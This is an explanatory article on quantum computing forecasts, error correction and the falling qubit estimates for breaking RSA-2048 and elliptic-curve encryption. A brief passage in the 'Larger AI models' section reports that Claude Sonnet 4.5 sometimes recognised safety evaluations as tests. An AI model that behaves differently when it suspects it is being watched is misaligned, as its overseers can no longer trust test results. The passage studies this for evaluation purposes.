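The 2021 paper estimated that a practical quantum computer would need a suppression factor of about 10. Willow's was 2.14, so reaching a low error rate would take many physical qubits for each logical qubit. Google calculated that an error rate of one in a million would take 1,457. Halving the physical error rate would reduce the error rate of a logical qubit of that size by a factor of more than 10,000.

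A different kind of hardware has now reached a suppression factor of 10. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Potter, 2026) reports a factor of 12, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 15, on Helios, a commercial Quantinuum machine that uses trapped ions (charged atoms) as its qubits. The test used color codes, which are related to the surface code, of distance 3, 5 and 7. The lowest logical error rate was about five in a million, with a range of three to nine.

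Quantinuum (2026) announced that this rate was a tenth of its record from the previous month and a hundredth of the best published rate on any other kind of hardware. Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories, who was not involved, said the logical qubit was nearly 100 times better than the physical qubits in it. He thought a scaled-up version could become reliable enough for useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits.

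If the suppression factor stayed at 12, five more steps, to distance 17, would reduce the error rate to about two in a hundred billion. That is below Willow's floor, but the calculation assumes that Helios doesn't reach a floor of its own first. Testing this assumption could take a long time because trapped ions work slowly. If one round of error correction takes a thousandth of a second, running 20 billion rounds, as Google did, would take nearly eight months. The Helios experiment is strong evidence about ordinary errors but provides little evidence about events that happen once in a billion rounds.

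Computing is also harder than storing information. On Helios, an operation on two logical qubits at distance 5 had an error rate of about seven in 100,000. This is roughly what the suppression factor implies for storage at that distance, so computing seems to add only modest error. Superconducting machines are further behind. In the simulations in *Surface code logical operations on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026), logical operations were close to the threshold at present error rates, and larger codes clearly helped only after physical errors had halved. Storage now improves with code size on more than one company's superconducting chips. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports this for selected areas of an IBM processor.

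### Larger AI models

AI developers have met surprises too, but the examples from 2025 look milder. Developers extrapolate from small models to large ones, and this predicts how well a large model will guess the next word better than it predicts what the model will be able to do. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025 as OpenAI's largest model so far, did worse at competition mathematics than the company's much cheaper o3-mini, which had been trained to reason step by step. Greater size had helped less than many people hoped, but it had not made the model worse, and training in step-by-step reasoning was already available as a remedy. Growth had also failed to fix long-term memory, the worst gap in GPT-5's score on the 2025 definition of AGI, but it had not caused that weakness. A closer parallel to the hidden floors is a model's ability to recognise a test. In September 2025 Anthropic reported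 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety evaluations that it was probably being tested. Developers can't discover this problem by studying a model too weak to recognise tests, and once it appears, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

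## Quantum computing milestones that were forecast and what happened

Forecasters have predicted when quantum computing would reach three milestones: a given number of physical qubits on a chip, working logical qubits, and useful work that ordinary computers can't do. Companies have met many of their targets for qubit counts. Logical qubits arrived more than a decade after the earliest target date, and since 2017 forecasters have kept predicting commercial use in about five years.

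The oldest targets below come from experts who first met in 2002 to write a plan for ARDA, which funded research for the American intelligence agencies. The second version of that plan is *A Quantum Information Science and Technology Roadmap* (2004). The National Academies reviewed the field in mid-2018, and the consultancy Forrester made its forecast, *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, in 2026. Companies set the other targets for themselves.

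| Kind | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qubit count | Rigetti, 2018: 128 qubits | 2019 | missed; 80 qubits in 2022 |
| Qubit count | IBM, 2020: 127, 433 and 1,121 qubits | 2021, 2022 and 2023 | all met on time |
| Qubit count | IBM, 2022: over 4,000 qubits | 2025 | dropped |
| Logical qubits | ARDA, 2002: one logical qubit, corrected repeatedly | 2007 | 2021 |
| Logical qubits | ARDA, 2002: a simple algorithm on several logical qubits | 2012 | partly met in 2023 |
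| Logical qubits | National Academies, 2018: logical qubits better than physical ones | early 2020s | 2024 |
| Logical qubits | IBM, 2025: 200 logical qubits | 2029 | open |
| Beating ordinary computers | National Academies, 2018: at any task, useful or not | early 2020s | 2019, disputed |
| Useful work | Google researchers, 2017: commercial use | 2022 | missed |
| Useful work | Microsoft, 2018: a commercial quantum computer | 2023 | missed |
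| Useful work | Forrester, 2026: commercially meaningful results | 2030 | open |

### Qubit counts

IBM has the best record on qubit counts. Its largest chip, the 1,121-qubit Condor, passed the size at which the National Academies had expected wiring to become impractical. But Condor performed only about as well as the 433-qubit chip before it, and IBM built its main machines around Heron, which had 133 qubits of higher quality. IBM later dropped its plan to reach more than 4,000 qubits in 2025, and its new chip that year, Nighthawk, had 120.

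Qubit counts are the easiest target to meet because a company can add qubits without improving them. By mid-2018 several companies had announced chips with more than 50 qubits, but none had published error rates for them. The largest superconducting machine with a published error rate was a 20-qubit IBM system, which made an error in about 5% of its two-qubit operations. The National Academies therefore proposed counting qubits at a fixed error rate. By that measure the count had taken more than two years to double, though it might have been doubling every year since 2016.

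A machine with 40 to 50 qubits and an error rate below 5% was projected to appear in 2019 if the faster pace continued. That October, Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits and an error rate of about 0.6%, so progress was faster than projected.

The National Academies estimated that a code-breaking machine would need about 16 doublings of the number of qubits and 9 halvings of the error rate. At one doubling a year from 2018, there would be enough qubits in 2034, and at one every two years, in 2050. They did not commit to a date, but said it would be "highly unexpected" for anyone to break RSA-2048 within a decade. That decade ends in about two years. Researchers have since lowered the number of qubits needed.

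### Logical qubits

ARDA's panel wanted researchers, by 2007, to store information in a logical qubit, correct its errors repeatedly, and transfer it to another set of physical qubits. This would take about ten physical qubits. The panel wanted them, by 2012, to run a simple algorithm on several logical qubits, which would take about 50 physical qubits.

The panel called its 2012 objective "a desired outcome, not a prediction", which seems to make it unfair to count a miss as a failed forecast, but it also wrote that it was "realistic to predict" small-scale error-corrected computing within a decade. When it updated the plan in 2004, it reported that most comments it had received called the goals ambitious yet attainable, and it considered whether to aim for more by 2012.

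Eleven years after the 2007 deadline, the National Academies found that machines with tens of qubits still couldn't measure individual qubits in the middle of a computation, which repeated error correction requires. In 2021 a team at Honeywell, whose quantum business became part of Quantinuum, repeatedly corrected both basic types of error in a logical qubit. Its machine had ten physical qubits, so the panel that set the 2007 goal was right about the machine's size, but the result came 14 years late. The five-year goal took 19 years, an average slip rate of 0.74 years per year.

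The 2012 goal is harder to score. In December 2023 a Harvard-led team reported running algorithms on up to 48 logical qubits, using as many as 280 atoms. But the team mostly detected errors and discarded the affected runs, instead of correcting errors throughout the computation. If this counts as success, the ten-year goal took 21 years, a slip rate of 0.52.

The National Academies' forecast for logical qubits that outperform physical ones was off by only a year or two. Google's Willow chip clearly achieved this in 2024. This looks like a large improvement over the forecasting of ARDA's panel, but the National Academies also made their forecast much closer to the event.

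The companies' current plans are more ambitious:

- **IBM** plans a processor in 2026 that combines error-corrected memory with logic, and a machine in 2029 with 200 logical qubits that can run 100 million operations.
- **Google** has a roadmap of six milestones. It counts two as done: beating an ordinary computer in 2019, and reducing errors by enlarging a logical qubit in 2023. The next is a logical qubit with an error rate of about one in a million. In 2021 Google said it aimed to have a useful error-corrected computer by 2029.
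- **Quantinuum** launched Helios in 2025, as planned, and aims for a fully error-corrected machine in 2029.

Experience with other very large engineering projects gives a reason to doubt the 2029 dates. People who had directed such projects, including ITER, all told the National Academies that they take at least eight to ten years from the final design to a working machine. IBM published its design in June 2025, so by this rule its machine would arrive between 2033 and 2035. IBM might be faster because it is building and testing the parts in stages, but its schedule allows only half the usual time.

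### Useful work

In March 2017, Hartmut Neven, the head of Google's quantum laboratory, and other Google researchers argued in Nature that small quantum machines could find commercial uses within about five years. In February 2025, Neven told Reuters that he expected applications possible only on quantum computers within five years. His date had moved from 2022 to 2030 in eight years, a slip rate of one year per year. The two goals differ slightly, because the 2017 article was about early machines without full error correction.

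Microsoft's forecast of a commercial machine within five years depended on a new kind of qubit made from Majorana particles. The main evidence for these particles was a 2018 paper in Nature that was retracted in 2021.

Others still forecast commercial uses within five years. For *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) asked quantum computing experts when machines too small to break codes would find commercial uses. More than half of those who answered gave about even odds or better within five years, by 2029. In 2026, Forrester also called commercially meaningful results feasible within five years. Measured from Google's 2017 forecast to Forrester's date of 2030, the slip rate is about 0.9. Of the quantum milestones in the table, only this one has kept receding as in the joke about fusion.

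Part of the difficulty is that ordinary computers keep improving. D-Wave has sold quantum annealers, a more specialised type of quantum computer, since 2011. According to the National Academies, better methods on ordinary computers cancelled out all the early speed advantages claimed for them. In 2019 Google said that its Sycamore processor had taken 200 seconds to do a task that would take a supercomputer 10,000 years. The task had no practical use, and IBM replied that a supercomputer could do it in two and a half days. In 2022 Chinese physicists reported doing a version of it in about 15 hours on 512 graphics processors.

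The analyst firm Gartner was more cautious. It put quantum computing on its list of emerging technologies eleven times between 2000 and 2017, and each time it said that commercial use was more than ten years away. The forecasts that are now at least ten years old were all correct.

### The Global Risk Institute surveys

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation that studies risks to the financial industry, has published a survey about quantum code-breaking every year since 2019. Experts estimate the likelihood that someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours, for periods ranging from the next 5 years to the next 30. For each period, they choose one of seven probability ranges, such as 5% to 30% or 30% to 70%. Michele Mosca and Marco Piani, who run the survey, average the tops of the chosen ranges to get a high estimate and the bottoms to get a low one.

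The upper readings for 2022 and 2023 below are from *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), and the panel size for 2022 is from *Predicting 2037*. The last column gives the year by which half of the panel thinks the chance is about even or better, estimated by linear interpolation between the ten-year and fifteen-year answers. The 2022 value is rougher than the others.

| Edition | Experts | Chance within ten years, upper reading | Half of the panel gives about even odds by |
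|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40 | 27% | about 2036 |
| 2023 | 37 | 31% | 2037 |
| 2024 | 32 | 34% | 2037 |
| 2025 | 26 | 49% | 2035 |

The estimated chance within ten years would rise even if no expert changed their mind, because the ten years end later in each edition. In 2022 the experts estimated the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2032, and in 2024 they estimated the chance by 2034. In 2022, someone who has always expected the machine in 2034 would have thought it unlikely to arrive within ten years, but by 2025 they would have thought it quite likely.

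To see whether opinions changed, we have to compare estimates for the same calendar year. The 2023 edition has an upper reading of 11% for 2028 and 31% for 2033, which implies about 27% for 2032. The same calculation gives about 26% in the 2024 edition. The upper reading for 2032 went from 27% to 27% to 26%, so the apparent rise in those years came entirely from the moving window. The slip rate was about zero, so the experts' dates were on schedule.

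Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* raised the upper reading of the ten-year figure from 34% to 49%, and the lower reading from 19% to 28%. In the 2024 edition, the upper reading rose by about four percentage points per year between the five-year and ten-year answers, so the passing of one year would account for a rise to only about 38%. Using the lower reading, the date at which the chance reaches 50% was about 2042 in both the 2023 and 2024 editions, and about 2040 in the 2025 edition.

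The older editions make this look more like a recovery. In 2019, at least half of the panel already gave about even odds or better by 2034. That date slipped by about three years between 2019 and 2023, or 0.8 years per year, then moved about two years earlier between 2023 and 2025. Over the six years, it slipped by about one year, or about 0.2 years per year.

According to a review of the latest edition by the security consultant Marin Ivezic (2026), Mosca and Piani say the dip in 2022 and 2023 occurred because the pandemic had reduced investment and interrupted some research. This may well be right, but there was still a delay.

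One panellist in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* had kept their probabilities roughly unchanged from the 2019 survey onwards, and acknowledged that doing so moves the expected date later and later. That is a slip rate of 1, meaning the projected date moves one year later with each year that passes.

The panel has also shrunk, from nearly fifty members in 2021, according to Inside Quantum Technology, to 26 in the latest edition. Ivezic's warning that two or three experts could shift the average dramatically, with so few people and such wide ranges, is somewhat overstated. An expert who moves up from the 5% to 30% range to the next one raises the upper average by about 1.5 points, so three of them would raise it by less than five.

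Experts leaving the panel could matter more. If the six-person drop after 2024 came entirely from pessimists who had chosen the 1% to 5% range, the upper average of the remaining 26 would have been 41% instead of 34%, without anyone changing their mind. Adding four points for the moving window brings it to about 45%, most of the way to 49%. This is an extreme case, but it shows that changed opinions need not explain much of the jump. A better comparison would follow the same people, as Mosca and Piani did in 2024 for the 14 experts who had taken part every year. Those experts' estimates for a given calendar year were more consistent than the whole panel's.

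Mosca and Piani also have a commercial interest in the result. Mosca runs evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe security products, and Piani works there. They declare this in the report. The probabilities come from outside experts, so bias is more likely in whom Mosca and Piani chose to ask and in how they present the answers, such as their warning that many organisations may face "an intolerable level of risk". Ivezic has a similar interest because his company helps clients replace their encryption.

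Only the earliest five-year forecasts can be scored so far. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2020* dates the first edition to November 2019, so that edition's five years ended in November 2024. The 2020 edition's ended in 2025. No one had built a code-breaking machine by either date. The low answers were therefore right, but this is little evidence of who forecast better. Someone who said 1% gave a 99% chance to what happened, compared with 90% for someone who said 10%, so the result favours the first by only 1.1 to 1. The boldest answers will be easier to judge. In the 2024 edition, 18 of the 32 experts gave less than a 1% chance of such a machine by 2029, while one gave more than 70%.

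### An extrapolation from 2020

In 2020 Jaime Sevilla and Jess Riedel tried to forecast the same event from hardware data instead of opinions. They collected the qubit counts and two-qubit error rates of machines built between 2003 and 2020, and combined them into a measure called the generalized logical qubit. This is the number of near-perfect qubits a machine could provide with error correction. It can be a fraction, so the measure also covers machines too small or too noisy to provide even one.

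"Forecasting timelines of quantum computing" (2020) assumed that superconducting machines would keep improving exponentially in both qubit count and gate error rate, and calculated when they would reach the 4,100 logical qubits thought necessary to break RSA-2048. The paper repeated the calculation on many random resamples of the data to estimate the uncertainty. It gave less than a 5% chance that such a machine would exist before 2039, and less than a 5% chance that superconducting hardware would demonstrate small-scale error-corrected computing before 2026.

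The 2026 forecast held up by its own measure. Google's Willow chip had only about 7% of the physical qubits it would need for one logical qubit with an error rate of one in a million, and breaking RSA-2048 requires a much lower error rate.

The 2039 forecast is still open but looks less secure than it did. Ivezic reports that a method published in 2025 needs only 1,730 logical qubits. If the number of logical qubits grows exponentially, hardware would meet this lower requirement a little more than one doubling time sooner. Sevilla and Riedel also left out other kinds of hardware, and the best error-correction results in 2026 came from trapped ions.

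Sevilla warned from the start that the 5% was not his own probability. It measured uncertainty in fitting the trend, on the assumption that the trend would continue without sudden breakthroughs. But the model left out the trade-off between the number of qubits and their quality, which made it optimistic. When pressed, he put the chance of a code-breaking machine by 2040 at no more than about 10%. The lower reading for 2040 in the latest survey is 51%. The two forecasts used different evidence and were made about five years apart, but they can't both be good estimates of the chance of the same event.

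### The sceptics

Some researchers think useful quantum computers will never arrive. The physicist Mikhail Dyakonov made a well-known case for this in IEEE Spectrum in November 2018, noting that ARDA's goal for 2012 was still unmet. His main objection was that no one could control the number of continuous quantities involved. A full description of 1,000 qubits takes about 10³⁰⁰ of them, far more than there are particles in the visible universe.

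But engineers control individual qubits and the interactions between pairs, so they don't have to set each number in the description of the quantum state separately. The number of controls grows far more slowly than the number of quantities in that description. Listing the odds of every possible outcome of 1,000 coin tosses would take just as many numbers, yet the coins are still easy to toss. Dyakonov was right that small continuous errors are a danger, but error correction deals with them because its measurements turn a slight error into either no error or a definite one that the machine can correct.

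The mathematician Gil Kalai's objection is easier to test. He expects errors in interacting qubits to be correlated, and argues that the effort of reducing noise grows so quickly with the size of the machine that error correction will never be worthwhile. He therefore predicted that nobody would make good logical qubits, and he has disputed Google's 2019 claim that its quantum computer beat ordinary computers.

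Recent results are strong evidence against Kalai's prediction. Willow and Helios both produced logical qubits that outperformed their physical ones. Correlated errors do occur, as Kalai expected, but the floor they set on the logical error rate fell by a factor of more than 10,000 when Google redesigned its chips. A redesign would not have lowered the floor if it were a fundamental limit at the first level of error correction. A limit might still appear in machines with thousands of logical qubits, which nobody has built.

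Most specialists expect engineering problems to cause more trouble than unknown physics. The experts in the 2024 Mosca and Piani survey ranked ordinary technical difficulties as the most likely cause of a long delay, with overlooked effects of known physics, such as correlated noise, a distant second. Klaus Mølmer, one of the experts, suggested that funding could also cause a delay, because governments will have less reason to pay for a code-breaking machine once the world has replaced its vulnerable encryption. Half of the panel put the chance of such a machine within 30 years below 95%. One expert never went above 50%, expecting that in 20 to 25 years either someone will have built it or researchers will know what is stopping them.

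## The falling number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048

When a quantum computer will break RSA-2048 depends on how fast the machines improve and how many qubits the task requires. Builders have missed many of their own target dates, but researchers keep finding ways to factor a 2048-bit number with fewer qubits. A leading estimate in 2012 was about 220 million physical qubits, and by late 2026 several estimates were below 100,000.

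### Estimates from 2012 to 2026

In 2012, Austin Fowler and colleagues estimated that factoring a number of about 2,000 bits would take 220 million qubits. People often quote the estimate as a billion, as Ivezic (2026) did in *Pinnacle Architecture* before correcting it.

Craig Gidney of Google co-wrote the 2019 estimate and wrote the 2025 one, *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*. Both are based on the same assumptions about hardware. The qubits sit on a square grid and interact only with their neighbours, one operation in a thousand goes wrong, and the machine completes a round of error correction every microsecond. The control system has 10 microseconds to react to a result. In his chart of earlier work, Gidney counts Fowler's estimate as comparable.

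Three groups published very different designs in 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) links qubits that are farther apart. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses single neutral atoms as qubits, which laser beams hold and move around. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses superconducting circuits that strongly resist one of the two basic types of qubit error.

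| Estimate | Physical qubits | Runtime | Hardware | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues, 2012 | 220 million | about a day | grid, links between neighbours | about 0.1% |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | grid, links between neighbours | 0.1% |
| Gidney, May 2025 | 0.9 million | 5 days | grid, links between neighbours | 0.1% |
| Pinnacle, February 2026 | 98,000 | about a month | longer links | 0.1% |
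| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | movable atoms, slow rounds | 0.1% |
| Pinnacle, October 2026 | 72,000 | 3.7 days | longer links | |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | cat qubits | 0.05%, one type of error only |

Both Pinnacle rows use Ivezic's figures. Iceberg Quantum, the Australian company that designed Pinnacle, has published no paper on the October release, and the table gives no error rate for that release.

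Only the first three rows can be fairly compared. From 2012 to 2025 the number of qubits fell by a factor of about 245, halving roughly every 20 months. But the 2025 design takes 15 times as long as the 2019 one. Multiplying qubits by days gives about 220 million qubit-days in 2012, 6.7 million in 2019 and 4.5 million in 2025. Between 2019 and 2025 the number of qubits fell by 95%, while the total work fell by only a third. The trade still helps a builder who can keep a machine running for days but can't make 20 million qubits.

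### How Gidney got below a million

Pappalardo and colleagues name three ways to reduce the number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048: a better algorithm, better error correction and better hardware. Gidney improved the algorithm and the error correction without assuming better hardware.

The algorithm multiplies a long series of numbers together and computes the remainder after dividing by the 2,048-bit number it is factoring. The obvious method keeps the running result in a register of 2,048 qubits, which researchers widely assumed was the minimum. In 2024 Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher used approximate residue arithmetic to make do with a smaller register.

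A small example shows how it works. Dividing 52 by 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders of 1, 2 and 3, and no other number below 105 (3 × 5 × 7) leaves the same three. To recover the number, multiply the remainders by 70, 21 and 15, add the results, and subtract 105 if the total is too big:

70 + 42 + 45 = 157, and 157 − 105 = 52

Someone who only wants the tens digit can drop the last digit of each number before adding. Then 7 + 4 + 4 = 15, and 15 − 10 = 5, so the answer is in the fifties. Dropping digits works because small errors stay small in a sum, though they would grow very large in a long chain of multiplications.

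Gidney's version uses about 21,000 small primes in place of 3, 5 and 7. The quantum computer handles them one at a time, reusing the same few qubits, and adds each contribution to a running total that is only 33 bits long. The total is slightly wrong, but the algorithm only needs to find how often a pattern repeats, and a small error doesn't hide that.

The largest remaining register holds the exponent, which determines which of the numbers get multiplied. Shor's original method needs 4,096 qubits for it, twice the length of the number being factored. Martin Ekerå and Johan Håstad showed that a little over half the length is enough for RSA numbers if the user runs the algorithm several times and combines the results. Gidney chose 2,048/2 + 2,048/8, or 1,280 qubits, which requires about nine runs.

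Residue arithmetic also takes many more operations. The most resource-intensive is the Toffoli gate, which flips one qubit only if two others are both 1. The 2019 design needed about 3 billion of these gates and the 2024 method about 2 trillion. Gidney reduced the number to 6.5 billion.

Gidney's other savings come from error correction. A logical qubit in active use takes a surface-code patch of distance 25, or 1,352 physical qubits including the space around it. But most of the 1,280 exponent qubits are idle at any moment. He stores these in blocks of smaller patches, with extra checks across the rows and columns of each block to help find errors. An idle logical qubit takes only 430 physical qubits.

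Toffoli gates also consume "magic states", specially prepared qubits that the surface code can't produce reliably in a single step. The 2019 design distilled good states from many poor ones, in factories of 120 patches each. The newer method first grows a fairly good state inside a single patch, testing it along the way and starting again if a test fails. That state needs less distillation, and a factory takes only 12 patches.

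The whole machine adds up as follows:

1,280 × 430 + 131 × 1,352 + 170,352 = 897,864

The 1,280 are the idle qubits, the 131 are in active use, and the remaining 170,352 physical qubits form a workspace of 126 patches that includes six magic-state factories. Gidney rounds the total up to a million in case the dense storage works slightly worse than he expects.

Each run takes about 12 hours, during which about 1,600 logical qubits each go through 43 billion rounds of error correction. That gives about 7 × 10¹³ chances for an error, so Gidney designed for a logical error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per round, at which 93% of runs finish without an error. Allowing for failed runs, the job takes 4.96 days.

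### What is left without better hardware

Gidney wrote that he saw no way to cut the number of qubits tenfold again without changing his physical assumptions. Two papers from November 2026 improve his circuit mainly by reducing the number of gates rather than qubits, which is consistent with his claim.

Sharma and Lau (2026), in *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, found that 55% of the Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit are used to look up numbers in tables. The circuit does a separate lookup for each prime, but every lookup uses the same address, so one lookup can serve several primes at once. Their version uses 1,806 logical qubits and 2.55 billion Toffoli gates, 46% fewer gates than the best version of Gidney's circuit of that size.

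Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, extended this by using large language models to search for changes to the whole circuit. Their main design shares each lookup among 22 primes and needs 978 million Toffoli gates and 2,433 logical qubits. On a stricter count it needs 1.001 billion gates, though slightly larger versions stay below a billion. Some errors these changes can cause occur about once in ten billion runs, too rarely for random tests to catch, so Li and colleagues calculated upper limits on them.

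Neither paper sets a new record for the fewest physical qubits. The circuit of Li and colleagues needs about a thousand more logical qubits than Gidney's, which would add 0.4 to 1.4 million physical qubits at his rates of 430 to 1,352 per logical qubit. Their smallest circuit uses 1,306 logical qubits, compared with 1,323 for the smallest version of Gidney's. The exponent register alone needs more than 1,024, so the number of logical qubits can't fall much further without another idea like the one from 2024. Such an idea is quite possible, since researchers were wrong about the previous minimum.

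### Estimates that assume different hardware

The Pinnacle design, which appeared nine months after Gidney's paper, needs about a tenth as many qubits. It uses low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in one block, whereas a surface-code patch stores one. Ivezic counts about 1,620 physical qubits in a Pinnacle block that stores 16 logical qubits, including the parts that do the computing. That is about 101 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 1,352 for an active logical qubit in Gidney's design.

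The drawback is that each check involves qubits that are not neighbours. In the original Pinnacle design, the qubits that have to interact also change during the computation, which doesn't suit superconducting chips because their wiring is fixed. *The Pinnacle Architecture with fixed connectivity of degree eight* (Webster, Peham and Cohen, 2026) adapts the design so that each qubit has at most eight fixed links. This version needs about 120,000 qubits running for a month to break RSA-2048. Iceberg's October release lowers that to 99,000 qubits running for five days.

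Another difficulty is decoding, which means inferring from the checks which errors have occurred. Ordinary electronics can do this fast enough for the surface code, but Pinnacle's codes are much harder to decode. The original paper's simulations used a method far too slow for a running machine, even though its runtime estimate assumed the same 10-microsecond reaction time as Gidney's. Decoders for related codes are improving. IBM has one that takes under half a microsecond for a 144-qubit code, but Pinnacle's main code has 510 qubits and must correct more errors at once.

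Gidney commented that the value of the Pinnacle result depends on how willing one is to accept its extra demands on hardware. He doubted some of its assumptions, including the reaction time, but added that longer links would still save a lot of qubits even if every detail were wrong. His reading seems right, and it means that the design needs fewer qubits but makes wiring and decoding harder.

Hardware speed matters just as much. The revised Pinnacle paper estimates that breaking RSA-2048 in a month takes about 94,000 qubits at one microsecond per round. With the same code and error rate but one millisecond per round, which is more typical of neutral atoms, it takes 9.5 million, because many parts of the machine have to work in parallel to make up for the slower pace.

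Cain and colleagues' design uses far fewer atoms but runs more slowly. Because lasers can move any atom to any other, the design can use even denser codes, one of which stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, not counting the qubits used to check for errors. They estimate that 102,000 atoms could break RSA-2048 in 97 days. The 10,000 atoms in their title could also do it, but Physics World's *new findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives a runtime of 120 years.

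Even this assumes one-millisecond rounds, while rounds in a recent experiment took several milliseconds. Researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array but have not yet computed with it. The largest atomic processors with error correction have used about 500 atoms.

The cat-qubit design needs the fewest qubits in the table but the largest improvement in a physical property. An ordinary qubit can suffer a bit flip, which swaps 0 and 1, or a phase flip, which changes the relation between them. In a cat qubit, adding photons to the circuit makes bit flips exponentially rarer but phase flips only somewhat more common. If bit flips become rare enough, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips, which takes far fewer qubits.

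The design by Pappalardo and colleagues for breaking RSA-2048 requires a cat qubit to last about 100 years on average between bit flips, far longer than anyone has measured. If it lasts only an hour, the design needs an extra layer of protection, which raises the total from 22,593 to about 45,000 qubits. Twice as many phase flips would raise the total only to 25,673. The low figure therefore depends mostly on bit flips being rare, but even the 45,000-qubit version needs about a twentieth as many qubits as Gidney's design.

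Most of these estimates come from people with a commercial interest in the hardware. Gidney works for Google, which builds superconducting machines. The neutral-atom paper's nine authors all belong to Oratomic, which is developing that approach, and nine of the cat-qubit paper's ten authors work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. Iceberg Quantum (2026) announced Pinnacle together with a $6 million funding round and said it was already working with hardware companies. Other researchers can check the arithmetic, so commercial interest probably has more effect on the choice of assumptions, such as how long a qubit will last or how fast a decoder will be.

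The standard assumption of one error in a thousand operations is optimistic for most superconducting machines. According to Ivezic, two-qubit operations on Google's Willow chip fail about 0.33% of the time on average. *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) recalculated the qubit requirement for RSA-2048 from measured superconducting error rates. The median was 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the top of the 90% range was about 40 times the bottom. The range is so wide because the required size of the error-correcting code rises steeply as the error rate approaches the error-correction threshold.

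### Elliptic curves

Quantum computers may break elliptic-curve encryption before they break RSA. Elliptic-curve encryption, which protects most secure web connections, relies on a different mathematical problem and uses much shorter keys, typically 256 bits. Short keys are an advantage against ordinary computers, but they make the encryption easier for a quantum computer to break. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that estimates of what it would take to break elliptic curves have fallen particularly fast.

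| Hardware | Qubits for a 256-bit curve | Runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Grid of qubits, one-microsecond rounds | about 500,000 | tens of minutes |
| Cat qubits | about 30,000 | 1 hour |
| Neutral atoms, faster design | 26,000 | 10 days |
| Neutral atoms, smallest design | about 10,000 | 3 years |

Cain and colleagues cite the grid figure from other work, the time for the smallest design comes from Physics World, and the other figures are the designers' own. On every kind of hardware in the table, breaking elliptic-curve cryptography is much faster than breaking RSA-2048. The qubit counts differ less than the times, and the cat-qubit design needs more qubits for elliptic curves than for RSA-2048, although Pappalardo and colleagues describe that figure as a rough upper limit.

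A forecast for "breaking encryption" could come true years before one for RSA-2048, because a machine would have to run reliably for ten days to break an elliptic-curve key and for three months to break RSA-2048.

### When the hardware meets the requirement

A simple model with invented figures shows how much a falling requirement can matter. Suppose the job needs a thousand times as many qubits as the best machine has. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the gap is about ten doublings. If hardware doubles every h years and the requirement halves every r years, they meet after

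log₂(gap) ÷ (1/h + 1/r) years

| Hardware doubles every | Requirement halves every | They meet after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | never | 20 years |
| 2 years | 4 years | 13 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 10 years |
| 4 years | 2 years | 13 years |

A forecaster who projects only hardware improvements will predict too late a date, which is an unusual error. Suppose the hardware needs ten doublings and each takes two years. She first predicts success in year 20. If the number of qubits required also halves every two years, only five doublings remain after five years, so she now predicts year 15. Her date has moved five years earlier in five years, a slip rate of −1. Early surprises in fusion had the opposite effect, since each discovery about how plasmas leak meant that the machine had to be bigger.

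The model's weakness is that it treats the two rates as independent. A tenfold cut in the number of qubits required saves 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years if each doubling takes two years. But if the cut depends on a new kind of link between qubits, and builders need five years to develop it before they can resume adding qubits, the net saving is only 1.6 years. Most of the reductions in 2026 were of this kind, while the reduction from 2019 to 2025 required no new hardware capabilities.

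The model also assumes steady progress. In *Expected and Unexpected Developments in Quantum Computing*, a talk on when RSA-2048 will be broken, Jaques (2025) treated the expected path separately from possible disruptions to it. The 2024 discovery about residue arithmetic was a disruption, and nobody could have predicted its date from a trend line.

### Why nobody has broken RSA-2048 yet

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has fallen sharply, but it started so far above the number available that a large gap remains. In 2019, Google's Sycamore chip had 53 working qubits and the estimate was 20 million, a gap of about 18.5 doublings. By 2025, Google's Willow chip had 105 qubits and the estimate was 0.9 million, a gap of 13 doublings. The gap therefore narrowed by 5.5 doublings, of which about 4.5 came from lower estimates and only one from more qubits.

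This comparison slightly understates the engineers' progress, since they also roughly halved the error rate in those years. But most of the apparent progress came from lower estimates of the number of qubits needed. If the estimate had stayed at 20 million, the gap would still be about 17.5 doublings.

The 2026 designs narrow the gap to between eight and ten doublings, if their assumptions hold. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Ivezic quotes, pointed out that Pinnacle assumes engineers can control 100,000 qubits about as well as they now control 100. He thought it had become important to ask how many years that would take, and suggested three, four or five as possible answers.

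Reliability is also far from what the estimates require. Google's long test of a repetition code found a floor of about one logical error in ten billion rounds, and Gidney's design needs a rate 100,000 times lower, about 10⁻¹⁵. At Google's floor, a machine with 1,600 logical qubits running a million rounds a second would have an error about every six seconds, and the run has to last 12 hours. Google has since found a plausible cause and a partial remedy, but nobody has yet shown a logical error rate close to 10⁻¹⁵.

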